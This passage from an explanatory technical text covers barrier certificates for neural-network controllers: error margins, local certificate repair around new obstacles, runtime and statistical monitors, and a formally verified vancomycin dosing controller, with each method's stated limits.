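∇B(x) · f(x) + ∇B(x) · e(x).

The first term is LB(x), which the verifier has checked. The second is at most the length of the gradient times the length of e. If the gradient has length at most G wherever B = 0, the second term is at most Gd there. The certificate therefore holds for the real machine if

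LB(x) < −Gd for every state x at which B(x) = 0.

For B = x² − 0.64, G is 1.6 and LB is −0.32 on the boundary, so the certificate tolerates any velocity error below 0.2. Multiplying B by ten doesn't raise this limit, because G and LB both grow tenfold. The limit is the speed at which the model's state moves inwards at the boundary, so it depends on where the boundary is. With B = x² − 0.25 the inward speed is 0.5, and with B = x² − 0.99 it is 0.005. Both of these certificates prove the same model safe from the same initial states, but the first tolerates a hundred times as much error.

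In discrete time, if the actual next state may differ from the predicted state F(x) by at most d, and B changes by at most L per unit of distance, the condition becomes B(F(x)) ≤ −Ld whenever B(x) ≤ 0. For the toy system with steps of 0.1 and B = x² − 0.64, this allows an error of just under 0.02 per step.

The same margin can also cover violations of several other assumptions. If the measured state is off by at most s and the policy's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, the action is off by at most Ks. In the toy system, the action adds directly to the velocity and K is 2, so the margin of 0.2 covers any sensor error below 0.1. This bound is conservative, since at x = 0.8 the policy still pushes hard enough for any reading above 0.4. If each action is held for a time h and the highest speed is v, the state moves by at most vh during that time, so the delay acts like a sensor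 error of that size. Rounding errors in the action count towards d as well. If several errors can occur together, their bounds add up.

The proof assumes that errors never exceed d, which is hard to justify. Measurements cover only errors that have already occurred, so they can't establish the largest possible error, and a failed motor may cause an error larger than any d chosen beforehand. A larger d also makes certificates harder to find, and for the toy system none exists once d reaches 0.5.

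### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

A margin for velocity error doesn't help with a new obstacle, because the error is in the unsafe set rather than the equations. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses obstacles that appear after deployment and stay, as may happen to a robot working in a mine. Its method keeps the old policy and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. By default, the box extends past the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 gets a box from 0 to 5.

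Inside the box, a local certificate B′ has to satisfy

- B′(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system can enter the box;
- B′(x) > 0 on the obstacle;
- B′(F(x)) ≤ λ′B′(x) for every other state x in the box, with λ′ between 0 and 1.

These conditions don't cover the step in which the system leaves the box. The local policy might steer round the obstacle and come out at a state where the old B is positive, from which the old certificate proves nothing. Lv and colleagues therefore add two conditions at the interface, with a positive constant α that puts the two certificates on a common scale:

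- α times the highest B′ just after entering is at most λ times the lowest B just before;
- the highest B just after leaving is at most αλ′ times the lowest B′ just before.

Suppose λ and λ′ are both 0.5, B is at least −0.4 before the system enters, and B′ is at most −0.1 afterwards. The first condition then requires α to be at least 2. If B′ can be as low as −0.3 before the system leaves, the second condition with α = 2 requires B to be at most −0.3 afterwards. This is stricter than necessary, since the system would be safe if B′ were at most zero after every entry and B were at most zero after every exit.

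The software first tries the repair that changes the least. It keeps the policy and all but the last layer of an existing certificate, and rescales the coordinates so that the box matches the region that certificate was trained on. The output of B′ is a weighted sum of the values in its last hidden layer, so at any state each condition is a linear inequality in those weights. The software then uses a linear program to look for weights that satisfy the inequalities at all points of a grid, with Lipschitz margins that extend the result to the states between them. If no such weights exist, the second stage adjusts the local policy to reduce the total violation and solves the linear program again after each adjustment. If that also fails, the third stage trains a policy and certificate from scratch inside the box.

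Lv and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, adding five randomly placed obstacles to each, one after another. All 20 repairs succeeded. They compared the repairs with retraining the whole controller and certificate, which they limited to two hours.

| Benchmark | Global retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
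| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83–86 s |

Global retraining failed for every obstacle after the first. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 therefore comes from only three cases, in which repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original policy.

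The linear program alone was enough in 15 of the 20 cases, but its success depended on the starting point. On Mountain Car and Pendulum, the first obstacle required local training from scratch. Later repairs started from the previous local certificate and needed only the linear program. Attempts to start from the original certificate failed in the first two stages for every obstacle. The size of the box also matters. For the third obstacle, shrinking the margin to 60% of its default made the repair fail on all four benchmarks. When the margin was enlarged to 140%, the linear program alone was no longer enough on any of them.

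Correcting actions during operation is an alternative, but it requires computation on every pass. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, a runtime method called shielding took 573 seconds, while the repairs took 96 seconds. Lv and colleagues consider shielding better suited to obstacles that soon disappear.

The repaired proof assumes that a perception system reports the obstacle's position correctly. Lv and colleagues leave out perception errors, model errors and noisy state estimates. They also assume that the system never steps directly from one repaired box into another. Until a repair is finished, no proof covers the new obstacle, so the machine has to stop or keep away from it.

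### Checking the certificate around the current state

Repair cannot begin until someone knows that something has changed. A monitor can detect unreported problems, and it can also replace a full verification that would take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a ReLU certificate during operation, only near the states that the system visits.

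At each time step, the monitor uses the equations of motion and the limits on the action, but not the policy, to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system continues. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0. It then checks the certificate's conditions in the linear region around that point and in neighbouring regions that overlap the set. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

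In the toy system, a monitor might be using the invalid candidate x² − 1.21 when the state is 0.5. The monitor has no access to the policy, so it has to allow for any force between −1 and 1. The furthest reachable state is 1.02 after 0.3 time units and 1.24 after 0.4. The monitor therefore gives no warning if its horizon is 0.3. With a horizon of 0.4, the reachable set includes unsafe states, so the monitor checks the boundary at 1.1, and the check fails. The certificate is indeed invalid, although the actual trajectory would have gone to zero.

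The system keeps moving while each check runs. If a new observation arrives every ε seconds and each check finishes before the next observation, the monitor has to look ahead h + 2ε seconds to guarantee the next h seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for horizons of up to 20 seconds. The static verifier SEEV had not finished after two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor found violations of that certificate in 5 of 323 runs with a horizon of 4 seconds, and in 164 with a horizon of 20 seconds. It gave no warnings for two smaller certificates that SEEV had proved valid.

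As long as the monitor gives no warning, the certificate's conditions hold along the trajectory for the next h seconds. This guarantee covers only those h seconds and requires a correct model, correct limits on the action and checks that always finish in time. An average check time of 16 milliseconds does not ensure that every check does. After a warning, safety depends on the fallback. In the toy system, pushing towards zero at full force works only while |x| is below 1, so a warning after that point would be too late. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may not react in time when the system is already close to the boundary.

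### Testing the certificate against observed behaviour

A monitor that predicts future states with the wrong equations may miss the change it should detect. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no model of the system. It tests a supermartingale certificate V for a noisy system, scaled so that V is at least 1 on unsafe states. The monitor collects evidence that the expected value of V rises, which cannot happen if the certificate is valid.

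The evidence is a number M that starts at 1. After each step, the monitor multiplies M by

1 + λ × (change in V),

where it has chosen λ ≥ 0 before seeing the change. If V is 0.2 and λ is 4, a rise of 0.05 multiplies M by 1.2 and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.8. Keeping λ at or below 1/V ensures that M never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of M cannot rise either, so by the earlier argument for supermartingales the probability that M ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The monitor raises an alarm at 20. This limit on false alarms holds however long the run lasts, which is what "anytime-valid" means, but it applies to each run separately. Over many runs, some false alarms are likely.

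The simplest choice is λ = 1/V, which makes M equal to the current value of V divided by its initial value. If V starts at 0.2, the alarm sounds only when V reaches 4, but the system may become unsafe as soon as V reaches 1. Cao and colleagues instead increase λ when V has recently been rising and set it to zero when V has mostly been falling. They tried both rules on two systems with invalid certificates. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states with their adaptive rule, compared with 18% on one system and 24% on the other with the simple rule.

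An alarm from the monitor is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but it doesn't mean the controller will fail. In one test, Cao and colleagues added noise that made a valid certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of the runs became unsafe.

Cao and colleagues applied the monitor to a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained policy, and introduced faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm and locking its joints at each alarm reduced this to 19 runs. In some of those, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up. The test used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which sped up detection but raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%.

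The statistical guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that an alarm will come in time, or at all. After an alarm, safety depends on the fallback. A robot arm can lock its joints, but a drone that switches off its motors falls, so its fallback may need a certificate too.

### A chain of proofs for a dosing controller

Verification results often come from several programs, and errors can arise when one program's results are passed to another. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) connect a network verifier to a proof assistant, a program like Lean that checks proofs. Their controller prescribes vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little may leave the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys.

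The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Every 12 hours it sets a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Sirman and colleagues trained it by supervised learning on synthetic data, not by reinforcement learning, but the proof doesn't depend on how they trained it.

The model treats the body as a single volume V_d that absorbs the drug at a rate kₐ and eliminates it at a rate kₑ. A dose D taken by mouth adds

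D kₐ / (V_d (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

to the concentration after a time t. This rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is pD, where p is a constant for each patient, and the contributions of successive doses add up.

If c is the concentration when the controller chooses a dose f(c), and C is the highest safe concentration, it is enough to prove that

c + p f(c) ≤ C for every c from 0 to C.

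The proof is by induction over the doses. The interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, so the contributions of all earlier doses are falling when the next one is due. From then on they add up to at most c, and the new dose adds at most p f(c), so the total stays at or below C until the following dose, when the same argument applies. In effect, B = c − C acts as a barrier certificate at the dosing times.

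The condition is linear in the network's output, so Marabou, the verifier from the docking study, can check it. Sirman and colleagues write the condition once in a specification language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement for the proof assistant Rocq. Marabou checks that the network meets the condition for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with temperatures of 36.5 to 40 °C and a range of white cell counts. Rocq checks the proof that the condition keeps the concentration safe after any number of doses. Using one specification for both reduces the risk that the two programs use different versions of the condition.

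Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking a proof, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the theorem. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to replace the axiom with a checkable certificate.

Another gap is that the network's design makes its doses always slightly positive, so the condition cannot hold exactly at c = C. The proof therefore treats doses below a small threshold as zero, and whatever delivers the drug would have to do the same. The printed theorem also counts only the controller's own doses in the total concentration. Drug already in the blood affects the choice of the first dose but is missing from the later totals. Counting it as an earlier dose that is past its peak should fix this.

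The medical assumptions are more serious. The proof assumes that kₐ, kₑ and V_d are known for each patient and that the concentration is measured exactly. If kₐ is ten times kₑ, then p is 0.774/V_d. With a V_d of 50 litres and a concentration 8 mg per litre below the limit, the largest permitted dose is about 517 mg. If the patient's kidneys clear the drug at half the assumed rate, that dose raises the concentration by about 8.8 mg per litre and takes it over the limit. The model also assumes the drug is taken by mouth, but hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a controller that prescribed almost nothing would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients.
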